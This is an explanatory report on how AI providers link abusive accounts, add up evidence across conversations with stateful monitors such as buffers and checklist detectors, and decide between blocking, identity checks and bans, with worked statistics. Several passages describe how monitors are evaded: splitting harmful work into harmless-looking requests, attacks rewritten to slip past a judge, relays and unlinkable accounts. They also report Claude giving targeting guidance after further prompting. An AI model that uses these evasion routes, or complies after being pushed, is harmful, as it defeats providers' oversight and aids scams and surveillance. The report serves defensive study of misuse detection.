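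| Shared trait | Accounts that have it | Chance that a random account has it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment card | 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 17.6 bits |
| The same long prompt | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 bits |
| One university's internet address | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 9.0 bits |
| One popular VPN service | 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |

Each extra bit halves the chance that a random account would match. If two traits are independent, their chances multiply and their weights add. Sharing both the card and the VPN service therefore counts for 21.9 bits, or a chance of 1 in 4 million. A provider with one million accounts would not expect to find an unrelated account that matched on both.

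The weight measures how unlikely a coincidence is, not how likely the accounts are to be abusive. Five accounts that share a card are almost certainly connected, but they may belong to a family or a small company.

The formula also underrates large operations, because their own accounts make their traits look common. If 5,000 accounts use the same odd instruction, it gets a weight of only 7.6 bits, less than the university's address gets. A provider can avoid this by counting how many customers used the instruction before those accounts appeared.

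### How strangers end up in one group

If 200 students on one course paste the same essay question into a model from the campus network on the evening before the deadline, any two of them share an address (9.0 bits) and a text (12.3 bits). The total of 21.3 bits makes their link stronger, by this measure, than the link between two people with the same payment card.

Students taking the same course may share an address and ask the same question on the same evening. These three matches have a single cause, so a provider that added their weights as if they were independent might mistake the students for a business that sells essays. Payment details and devices would help correct this error, since most of the students would have their own.

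A commercial VPN can make people with even less in common look connected, because it sends many customers' traffic through a small set of IP addresses. Someone in Leeds comparing mortgages may appear at the same IP address as a scam worker in Cambodia.

People can share an IP address without choosing to. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet companies often put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address without their knowledge, a practice called carrier-grade NAT. Sharing is most common in places such as Africa and parts of Asia because the older addressing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago.

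Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, found that these websites rate-limited requests from carrier-grade addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet bots sent a smaller share of the traffic from carrier-grade addresses, 7 percent on average compared with 13.1 percent. A linking system that relied heavily on addresses would probably make the same mistake and put more innocent people from Nairobi than from Toronto into suspicious groups.

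Cloudflare's remedy is to identify the shared addresses. Its classifier relies mainly on how varied the traffic is, because a thousand households use more kinds of software and visit more unrelated websites than one household. It correctly classified 98 percent of the addresses in a test set. A provider with a list of shared addresses could give them little or no weight when linking accounts.

### Accounts that act at the same time

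Facebook had this problem on a very large scale, since some addresses were each used by more than 100,000 people a day. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system called SynchroTrap that also took timing into account. It linked two accounts only if they did the same thing from the same address, or to the same target, at about the same time and over a sustained period.

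The system works in five steps:

1. It separates activity by function, such as logging in, uploading photos or following people on Instagram, because an operation may coordinate only one of these.
2. It records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either the address the action came from or its target, such as the page that an account "liked".
3. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object and fall within a set period, for example an hour.
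4. It divides the number of matching actions by the number of distinct actions the two accounts took over a longer period, such as a week. If each account followed ten people and eight of the follows matched, they made twelve distinct follows between them, and their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.
5. It draws a line between accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and finds the connected components.

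Facebook then discarded small groups, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious. In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Staff inspected random samples and confirmed that 99 to 100 percent of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the function. Facebook already had other detectors for three of the five functions, and these had missed 76 to 98 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected there.

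These figures show high precision for large groups, but they don't include the system's recall. The minimum size would also exclude many of the operations that AI providers describe, including the nine freelancers' accounts and the 29 accounts that one person in Bangladesh used.

Cao and colleagues give two economic reasons why malicious accounts act together. Operators run many accounts from a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of followers by a certain date. Both reasons apply to operations that abuse AI models, but timing would probably be weaker evidence in an AI provider's records than on a social network. Many unrelated companies schedule software to run at midnight, often from the same cloud service's addresses, so their requests would arrive together every night.

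### Judging an account by its neighbours

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Facebook detector that uses the graph to score one account at a time, without dividing the graph into groups. It uses only information about the people and things connected to the account. An operator can control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

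The detector starts from an account and collects its friends, groups, devices and internet addresses. It then collects what those are connected to, taking a random sample if there are too many. From these it calculates averages, percentiles and similar summaries, such as the average age of the friends' accounts. This produces more than 20,000 features per account.

The researchers deliberately left out the account's own features. When they tried including whether a user had posted a link, the model flagged almost everyone who had posted one.

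With so many features, a model needs a lot of training data, and careful human labels are expensive. Facebook therefore trained the detector in two stages. A neural network first learned from more than 30 million accounts that cruder rules or user reports had marked as abusive, along with a much larger number presumed innocent. The network reduced the 20,000 features to a short list of numbers. Facebook then trained a set of decision trees on those numbers, using 240,000 accounts that trained reviewers had labelled.

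In a month of normal operation, at least 97 percent of the accounts the detector flagged were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that abusive accounts made up 3.8 percent of active accounts during that month, and would have made up 5.2 percent without the detector. By that estimate, the detector caught roughly 27 percent of the abusive accounts that Facebook's other defences had missed.

In an offline test where half the accounts were abusive, the detector had a recall of 50 percent at a precision of 95 percent. If only 5 percent had been abusive and the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have fallen to about 50 percent. Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold for real users, which would explain why the detector caught a smaller share of the abusive accounts there.

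Judging accounts by their connections can also harm users who are connected to abusive accounts. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who uses many abusive accounts to befriend a victim so that the detector flags the victim too. They think this would be difficult because the victim would have to accept many friend requests. A flagged user can also ask for a human review.

An AI provider would face a greater risk of this kind because it has no network of friendships to examine. On Facebook, friendships with real people are the hardest part of the graph for operators to fake. A provider mostly has payment cards, devices and addresses, which operators can buy and strangers may share.

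The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) cites many newer detectors that use graph neural networks, which learn from data how to combine information about a point's neighbours. Xu and colleagues also experimented with these networks and saw signs of better performance, but the networks required much more computation.

### Counting weak signals where they meet

A recent system from Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, instead uses very simple arithmetic. In the second half of 2025, fraudsters in one of its markets opened thousands of accounts and used discount codes to pay for fictitious trips with colluding drivers. Using a discount code is weak evidence of fraud. On one day at the height of the attack, only about 16 percent of the passengers who used one were fraudsters.

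He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, therefore assess the drivers instead of the passengers. For each driver, they calculate

z = (d − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t)

where d is the share of the driver's trips that used a discount, p is the share across the whole market and t is the driver's number of trips. Suppose 5 percent of all trips use a discount, but 95 of one driver's 100 trips do. That driver's score is about 41. For drivers with few trips, the researchers first move d towards the market average, so that two discounted trips out of two don't set off an alarm.

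With a threshold of 10, the method picked out 84 drivers on the day of the attack. It flagged 3,650 of their passengers, of whom 3,322 were confirmed fraudsters, so precision rose from 16 to 91 percent. Recall was above 99 percent among the fraudsters Grab knew about. The system has run on live data since December 2025, and analysts review its results before Grab blocks anyone.

The choice of what to count mattered more than the calculation. When He and Loh ranked drivers simply by their number of discounted trips, they got the same list as the calculation gave at the strictest threshold. The method works because thousands of fake passengers have to share a small number of drivers. Passenger accounts are easy to open, but each driver or merchant who receives money has to pass identity checks. He and Loh argue that fraudsters therefore cannot operate on a large scale, keep costs low and spread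 the money among many recipients at the same time.

Any weak signal from a single AI account could take the place of the discount code in this calculation, but an equivalent for the driver is harder to find. The victims of the Date Bait scam paid outside OpenAI's view, as victims of most scams do. A provider might count signals at a payment card or an app that many accounts serve, but operators can replace these more easily than a colluding driver. He and Loh regard the method's use on other kinds of platform as an untested hypothesis.

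### Seventy websites and one account

Published investigations of AI misuse rely more on finding a few unusual connections than on formulas. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news websites, a case Anthropic labels GTG-54002, had only one Claude account. A graph of Claude accounts would therefore have shown no connections, and the useful ones were between the websites.

The agency registered all the websites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them behind a single deployment (one installation of the software that serves web pages). Anthropic traced that deployment to the agency's account. The sites looked independent. They published in about 20 languages and took different political sides, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite slants for different readers, so grouping them by opinion would have separated them.

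On September 11, 2025, the websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Each website had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles. Most of these accounts were created in June and July, at the same time as the websites.

The three-minute interval is weak evidence by itself, because honest newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical articles within minutes. Many small publishers also use the same hosting company. A shared deployment is much rarer, and the articles carried the names of journalists who didn't exist. Together these facts are strong evidence that one business ran the websites, but weaker evidence of who paid for the articles. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had an interest in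 the Congo conflict, but could not confirm who they were.

### A shared playbook

The operation Anthropic calls GTG-84006, which supported the exiled Iranian opposition group People's Mojahedin, had almost the reverse pattern. It involved several people whose accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so a search for common cards, devices or addresses would have found nothing.

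Anthropic linked the accounts by how they worked. They followed the same playbook in every workspace of their shared agent platform, sent their drafts to a committee for approval, and repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". They also replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". At least four of them worked for official media outlets of the group's political wing.

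The slogan is the weakest of these links because any supporter of the group might use it. A provider that linked accounts by shared beliefs would treat a political movement as an operation. The references to contracts and committee approval are more convincing because they concern how the work was organised. Even so, Anthropic could not establish how much central control there was. A shared playbook might mean that one office directed everyone, or that separate teams had received the same manual.

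Matching text can also mislead in less political cases. Thousands of people may copy the same long prompt from a popular website, so their accounts would share that text. The provider could detect this by counting how many other customers use the passage, but it would need to check all its accounts, not only those it already suspects.

### Pools with thousands of accounts

The largest groups of accounts in Anthropic's September report belong to campaigns to copy Claude. According to Anthropic, Chinese AI companies collected huge numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through relays that held pools of fraudulent accounts. Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each one was.

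| Company | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |

Moonshot's accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, but most of them, like the 29 Bangladeshi accounts, would probably have passed a check for heavy use.

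The accounts' registration details could also look unrelated. One of Alibaba's pools, with nearly 5,000 accounts, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through ordinary homes. The requests were much more alike, because Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each one, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered. In a population of one million accounts, an instruction that 3,500 of them use provides only 8.2 bits of evidence. It is much stronger evidence if hardly anyone used it before the campaign began.

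Even a correctly linked pool of accounts may have several users. After Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba moved to a second, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared cards or proxies can show that the accounts came from the same supplier, but the content of the requests is better evidence of who was using them. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

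Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, describes one relay network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single set of records necessarily shows all of it. SecurityBrief UK reports that this network also mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to detect.

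The account and request counts come from Anthropic's own records, but Anthropic identified the companies by interpreting those records. It has high confidence in these identifications, but it competes with the companies, and its report gives more detail about how they extracted Claude's reasoning than about how investigators linked each pool of accounts to the company using it.

### One account with a dozen users

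Linking can show that several accounts belong to one actor, but a single account can also carry the activity of several unrelated people. Anthropic describes an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days and was in fact a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The work that concerned Anthropic came from one of those customers and took about an hour.

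Someone had opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The logins came through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Those traces connected the relay to a supplier of fraudulent accounts, but not to its customers.

Suppose that twelve people use a relay equally and one of them is running a romance scam. If a provider averages activity across the account, it may look harmless and the scammer may be missed, because eleven twelfths of the material is unrelated to the scam. If an investigator treats all the material as one person's work, the scammer gets blamed for what the other users did, such as writing accounting software or revising for a chemistry exam.

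A relay can also create false links in the graph. For example, a customer might paste the same long document into the relay and into their employer's legitimate account. The matching text would connect the employer's account to the relay, and through the relay to the scammer.

A provider can reduce this risk by treating each session in a suspected relay separately and linking sessions only if they share a language, a subject, a set of files or some other distinctive trait. This will sometimes count one customer as two, for instance when somebody translates letters in the morning and writes code in the afternoon. The provider can still ban the relay for reselling access without permission, but it needs separate evidence before it treats any customer as part of the scam.

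## Adding up evidence across conversations

Once a provider knows which sessions belong together, it has to judge them together, because operators can spread a harmful project over requests that each look harmless. Most safety checks evaluate each conversation separately. Stateful monitoring keeps evidence about an account across sessions, so forty slightly odd sessions together can be stronger evidence of misuse than any one of them.

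Adding up evidence helps only if innocent customers rarely reach the same total. A romance scam needs affectionate messages, an invented biography and an explanation of how to buy cryptocurrency. Few people ask for all three, but a novelist writing about scams might.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a buffer of up to 30 prompts for each user. A small model scores every prompt for harm, and the buffer keeps the highest-scoring ones from the user's history. When a new prompt arrives, another model processes the buffer, ordered from most to least harmful, and classifies the user as abusive or not. If the user is classified as abusive, the system refuses their later requests.

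A simpler method is to read only the user's latest prompts. The researchers found that this worked when about half of an abusive user's prompts were harmful, but failed when harmless prompts crowded out the harmful ones. Hybrid operations can cause this unintentionally. If a scam worker sends 200 prompts a day, mostly to translate small talk, a revealing prompt from the morning is no longer among the latest 100 by the afternoon.

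To test the buffer, the researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. Innocent users' prompts came from questions on sensitive subjects, such as biosecurity, that leading models almost always answer. Abusive users mixed such prompts with others based on questions that the models refuse. The main measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that an abusive user gets a higher score than an innocent one.

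With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for buffers. With the much smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, even though the researchers had fine-tuned that model on examples of the same attacks. More of a user's history apparently helps only if the judge can connect the prompts to one another.

An AUC of 0.86 doesn't show how many innocent users a provider would flag. When abusive users had sent many harmless prompts, false alarms still rose significantly with every judge the researchers tried.

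The buffer can also make innocent users who send many prompts look worse than they are. If a pharmacist has sent 30 prompts, the buffer holds all of them, but if the pharmacist has sent 400, it holds only the most alarming 7.5 percent. If 30 of those 400 prompts were about overdoses, the judge would see only those 30. Giving the judge the user's total number of prompts might reduce this error.

### Counting the parts of a harmful project

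*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that carries forward a checklist instead of a selection of prompts. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of harm requires. After each session, a model reads the AI's output and marks each component yes or no. The detector combines the sessions with a logical OR, so an account has a component if at least one session produced it. It flags the account when the share of components marked yes passes a threshold.

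Suppose a harmful project requires components A, B, C and D, and the threshold is 75 percent.

| Session | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tuesday | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wednesday | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thursday | No | No | No | No |
| Friday | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Whole account** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

By Friday the account has three of the four components, so Magnet flags it. Wednesday's repeat of A and Thursday's harmless session don't change the count. A reviewer can also see why the account was suspicious, which is harder with a single harm score.

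Magnet ignores the user's prompts because people can lie about their purpose, while the model's output shows what they obtained. But prompts contain some of the best evidence of misuse by hybrid operations, such as the Bangladeshi propagandist's admission that the news was fake. Isak and Dressman recommend assessing intent as a separate signal.

Marks never expire, so they accumulate on innocent accounts too. Suppose each harmless session has a 1 percent chance of earning each mark, independently of the others. An innocent user then has a 0.3 percent chance of collecting at least three of the four marks after ten sessions, and a 53 percent chance after 100. Letting old marks expire would protect heavy users but would miss slow projects.

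### An F1 score of 84 percent

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together, much like the buffer.

They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The session-by-session detector had a precision of 96.2 percent and a recall of 44.6 percent. Its F1 was 61.0 percent, lower than the ordinary average of the two, 70.4 percent.

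Unlike recall, F1 depends on the base rate. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases, on which Magnet caught 126 attacks and raised six false alarms, while the session-by-session detector caught 75 and raised three. The last two columns of the table assume the same error rates at a base rate of 1 percent.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Precision at 1% base rate | F1 at 1% base rate |
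|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 20.2% | 27.8% |
| Selected messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 14.9% | 24.6% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 17.5% | 28.4% |

Magnet's lead in F1 over session-by-session checks shrinks from 23 points to less than one. It still finds far more abuse but raises twice as many false alarms, which matter much more when nearly everyone is innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 for this reason and reports recall at a fixed false positive rate. The two methods' false alarm rates are based on three and six errors, so a few different verdicts could change the ranking.

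The evidence that Magnet beats the message-selecting detector is weak, since Magnet caught only five more attacks. The test may also favour Magnet, because it counted an attempt as an attack if the attempt achieved at least half of the items on a list of components, and Magnet works by counting components. Some of the "innocent" cases were failed attacks, so flagging them counted as a mistake, even though a provider would probably want to know about someone who tried to build a phishing kit and got a third of the way.

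Magnet's recall fell less with repetition, which is common in accounts that run scripts. When the researchers filled histories with copies of one session, recall at the heaviest repetition fell from 59 to 43 percent for the message-selecting detector and from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet. At one intermediate level, though, the message-selecting detector did better.

None of these scores measures whether the alarm came in time. If Magnet waits for all four components before flagging an account, the operator already has everything by then. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 agent transcripts and gave credit only for a first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Their better monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on projects split into harmless-looking requests, but every monitor was poor at raising the alarm within that period. These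 were single transcripts, and timing the alarm across weeks of sessions is unlikely to be easier.

### Reading the whole history can be worse

Models can now read very long documents, so a provider could give a model a user's complete history. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, using simulated attempts, each spread over many sessions, to make companies' AI agents break their rules. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each session alone, the complete log, or 50 messages that a ranking program had selected.

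The harder version of the test had 26 attacks and 28 innocent cases, of which 14 deliberately resembled attacks.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on the 14 confusing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 14 | 9 |
| Complete log | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 19 | 3 |

The complete log always fit within the model's limits, so the judge had all the evidence, but it still missed half of the attacks. Azarafrooz attributes this to the amount of irrelevant material around the important messages.

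The comparison with session-by-session judging is less informative, because another model had rewritten the attacks to evade that judge. The judge had caught all 26 before they were rewritten. The set is also small and artificial, and Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, warns against treating its results as rates for real traffic. Still, together with the Magnet results, these results suggest that a provider should select evidence before asking a model to judge it.

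### Searching across accounts

All three tests assume that the provider knows which sessions belong to the same user. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and group requests by content, regardless of which account sent them.

An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and puts it in the group with the most similar numbers, or starts a new group. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. This final step is slow but rare, so about 99 percent of requests have almost no delay.

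The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in a stream of ordinary conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8 percent of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47 percent. An ordinary monitor caught 55 percent at the same false positive rate.

That false positive rate is a share of conversations, not accounts. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 innocent ones, it would mean refusals in about 400 innocent conversations. Catching roughly 85 percent of campaigns meant refusing about 3 percent of innocent conversations when there were ten for every harmful one, and 4.3 percent when there were a hundred. The share of abuse in a large provider's traffic is probably much smaller than in either case.

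Grouping by content works only if the parts of a project resemble one another. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detection policies on accounts that the provider could not link. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests.

### How real teams differ from simulated users

The buffer and Magnet add up evidence for one user at a time, but a hybrid operation may have a different account for each worker. If the team in the example used one account for A and C and another for B, the accounts would have 50 and 25 percent of the components, and Magnet would flag neither. The provider has to link the accounts before it adds up their evidence. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this limit and suggest combining accounts by payment details or devices.

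A relay causes the opposite error. If one customer obtains A, another B and a third C, the relay's account has three of the four components even though no customer has more than one. Magnet would flag the account for a project that doesn't exist.

Real operators also do part of the work elsewhere, whereas in the simulations an AI model produces every component that counts. If a team makes two of the four components by hand, or with another company's model, its account can never show more than 50 percent of them. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent would catch the team, but it would also flag every innocent account with two components.

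Magnet works only if someone has described the harm in advance, and Isak and Dressman tested it on only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. Investigators could turn a known case such as Date Bait into a list of components, but these would include adverts, sales scripts, translations and staff reports, which any company selling abroad might need. The dating studio in China would be even harder to detect this way, since its outputs matched those of an honest companion app.

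A related weakness is that the buffer can keep the right prompts only if the first model scores them as harmful. Brown and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard 3 they had trained on biology and cybersecurity prompts. The ordinary version is one of the three filters that flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations in Gressel and colleagues' study. If every message in a scam gets a low score, the 30 the buffer keeps are close to a random sample. A provider would have to retrain the scorer on scams, and even then scam messages would be hard to distinguish from real courtship.

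Some hybrid operations can be detected without adding up evidence across conversations. The Date Bait report that listed each victim's "kill" value was strong evidence of misuse on its own, and checking that one session might have been enough. Cross-session detectors would be most useful against teams that keep reports like this away from the model.

### What providers say they run

Anthropic and OpenAI both say some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has generally required business customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, the two newest from November 2026, and explains that their safeguards examine a period of use instead of one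 request at a time.

For customers who can't accept that storage, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system in which the customer can hold the data. Automated checks analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer. This would help a bank with a stolen API key, but it would do less about a front company whose own staff ran the scam, because they would receive the warnings.

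OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts and outputs of customers with zero data retention, and its safety systems had judged each of their interactions separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. In August the company was testing it with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September.

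Neither company's announcement explains how its system combines evidence, and neither gives a recall or false positive rate. A 30-day window would cover only part of a romance scam that lasts three months. But a scam compound works on many victims at once, so a month of its traffic could contain every stage of the scam, with different victims at each stage.

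## From a suspicious score to a ban

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A test with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 900 of the abusive accounts and 9,990 of the innocent ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 percent. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about eleven innocent accounts for each abusive one.

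A second signal can make the list much more precise. If it appears in 80 percent of abusive accounts and 4 percent of innocent ones, and is independent of the first, requiring both signals leaves 720 abusive accounts and about 400 innocent ones. Precision rises to 64 percent, but recall falls to 72 percent because some abusive accounts don't show the second signal. A third signal of the same quality would raise precision to 97 percent and lower recall to 58 percent.

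It is easier to compare signals by using odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 999. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in abusive accounts divided by how often it appears in innocent ones. The first test has a ratio of 90/1 = 90 and the second signal a ratio of 80/4 = 20, so the odds become

(1/999) × 90 × 20 ≈ 1.8

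or a probability of 1.8/2.8, which is again 64 percent. The first test is much the stronger of the two, although its precision alone is so low.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent. Suppose the first test flags accounts that share an internet address with a known scam, and the second signal is VPN use. Perhaps only 4 percent of innocent customers use a VPN, but many of the 9,990 innocent accounts flagged by the first test share the scammers' address because they use the same VPN. If 60 percent of them do, the second signal leaves 5,994 innocent accounts instead of 400, and precision rises only to 11 percent because the provider has largely counted the same fact twice.

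To discover such an overlap, a provider has to investigate a sample of the accounts that the first test flagged and measure how common the second signal is among the innocent ones. A second signal is also more useful if it has a different cause from the first. For example, an innocent person who shares a VPN with scammers has no particular reason to write staff reports about how much each victim can still pay.

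### From a flag to an investigation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Cases may start with detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve Anthropic's safeguards and share what they learned where relevant.

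An investigation can move well beyond the flag that started it. In a case from May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange in which a user sought help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators continued despite the blocks because the work was planned for a military research institute.

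They found that the request had come through a relay serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research could help develop vaccines.

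Investigators don't need to identify an actor before banning an account. Anthropic could not link a Chinese project on a torpedo-interception system to a specific organisation, but it banned the account for weapons work and for using Claude from an unsupported region. Another operation tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur armed groups. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Knowing who was paying would help a government respond, but the recruitment messages broke Anthropic's rules regardless of who paid.

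The official reason for a ban may be simpler than the original suspicion. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of animal venom toxins that could have led to painkillers or to harmful agents. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which is far easier to establish than whether the research was dangerous.

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, required by the EU's Digital Services Act, describes a more automatic process for ordinary rule-breaking. A system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and repeated violations can lead to termination. Staff typically reviewed the individual violations that counted towards a termination, and a person reviewed any appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may" review flagged content.

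Counting violations works for someone who keeps asking for forbidden material, but would probably miss a scam team that mainly asks for translations. For such groups, OpenAI relies on patterns of behaviour across interactions. Its investigators also search for scams without waiting for an account to accumulate violations.

### Choosing a response

A provider can respond before it is sure enough to ban anyone. The table compares five responses.

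| Response | What it can stop | Cost to an innocent customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One harmful answer | One lost answer | The user can try again or use another model |
| Limit the account | Heavy use, or use of the strongest models | Worse service | Lighter misuse continues |
| Require an identity check | Users who can't or won't verify themselves | Delay and less privacy | A genuine identity doesn't prove honest intent |
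| Ban one account | Further use of that account | Loss of the service | Other accounts in the group continue |
| Ban the linked group | Use of all known accounts | Loss of the service, possibly for many people | A false link can spread the mistake |

Blocking requests works best when each request is plainly harmful. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware made ten such requests directly, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security services but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten citizens to target for "control".

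Restrictions can still reduce the harm. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help. But restrictions at one company can move the work to another. When the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, stronger safeguards made this difficult, so its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

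Anthropic can ask for proof of identity as a step between restricting an account and banning it. Its systems may do this when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and accounts that fail the check lose access.

The right response depends on the probability of abuse and on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, B the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm the response would do to an innocent customer. The response does more good than harm on average if

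pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C/(B + C). If a ban would prevent 10 units of harm and a wrongful ban would cause 90, the provider should ban an account only if p is above 90 percent. An identity check might prevent 5 units, since some operators would pass, and cost an innocent customer 5. Its threshold is 50 percent. An account that showed both signals in the opening example, with a probability of 64 percent, should therefore face an identity check but not a ban.

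The units are invented, and choosing them is a moral judgement. If the suspected project were a weapon, B might be large enough to justify a ban at a much lower probability. OpenAI says it considers legal requirements, severity and past violations when it chooses a response, but doesn't say how much weight it gives each.

Banning a whole group adds a second source of error, because the provider has to be right about both the abuse and the links between accounts. In four weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actors. In one of these cases, the Russian drone project, eight of the nine linked accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine made sense because the freelancers could have moved the project to any account that remained. But if Anthropic had linked one of the eight by mistake, its owner would have found it very hard to appeal, because nothing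 in the account's history would explain the ban.

### Ban now or keep watching?

An immediate ban stops the known accounts but may warn the operators before investigators have found the others. Watching the accounts longer could reveal the whole group but would allow more abuse in the meantime.

If investigators know of 5 accounts in a 30-account operation and need 10 days to find the other 25, waiting to ban the whole group gives the operators 30 × 10 = 300 more account-days of use. If investigators ban the 5 immediately, the other 25 would take 12 days to reach that total, so waiting reduces total use only if those 25 would otherwise stay active for more than 12 days. This assumes that operators don't replace banned accounts, which they often do.

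It also treats every day of use as equally harmful. The Chinese dating studio needed Claude for each new message from a persona, so a ban at any point would have interrupted its service. In Mali, by contrast, a consultant used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but didn't affect the system, which was already in use. When someone uses a model to build something that can run without it, a late ban may achieve very little.

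Investigators who wait to ban a scam operation may be reading messages to people who are about to lose their savings. They could block the worst requests while they watch, though a sudden series of refusals might warn the operators.

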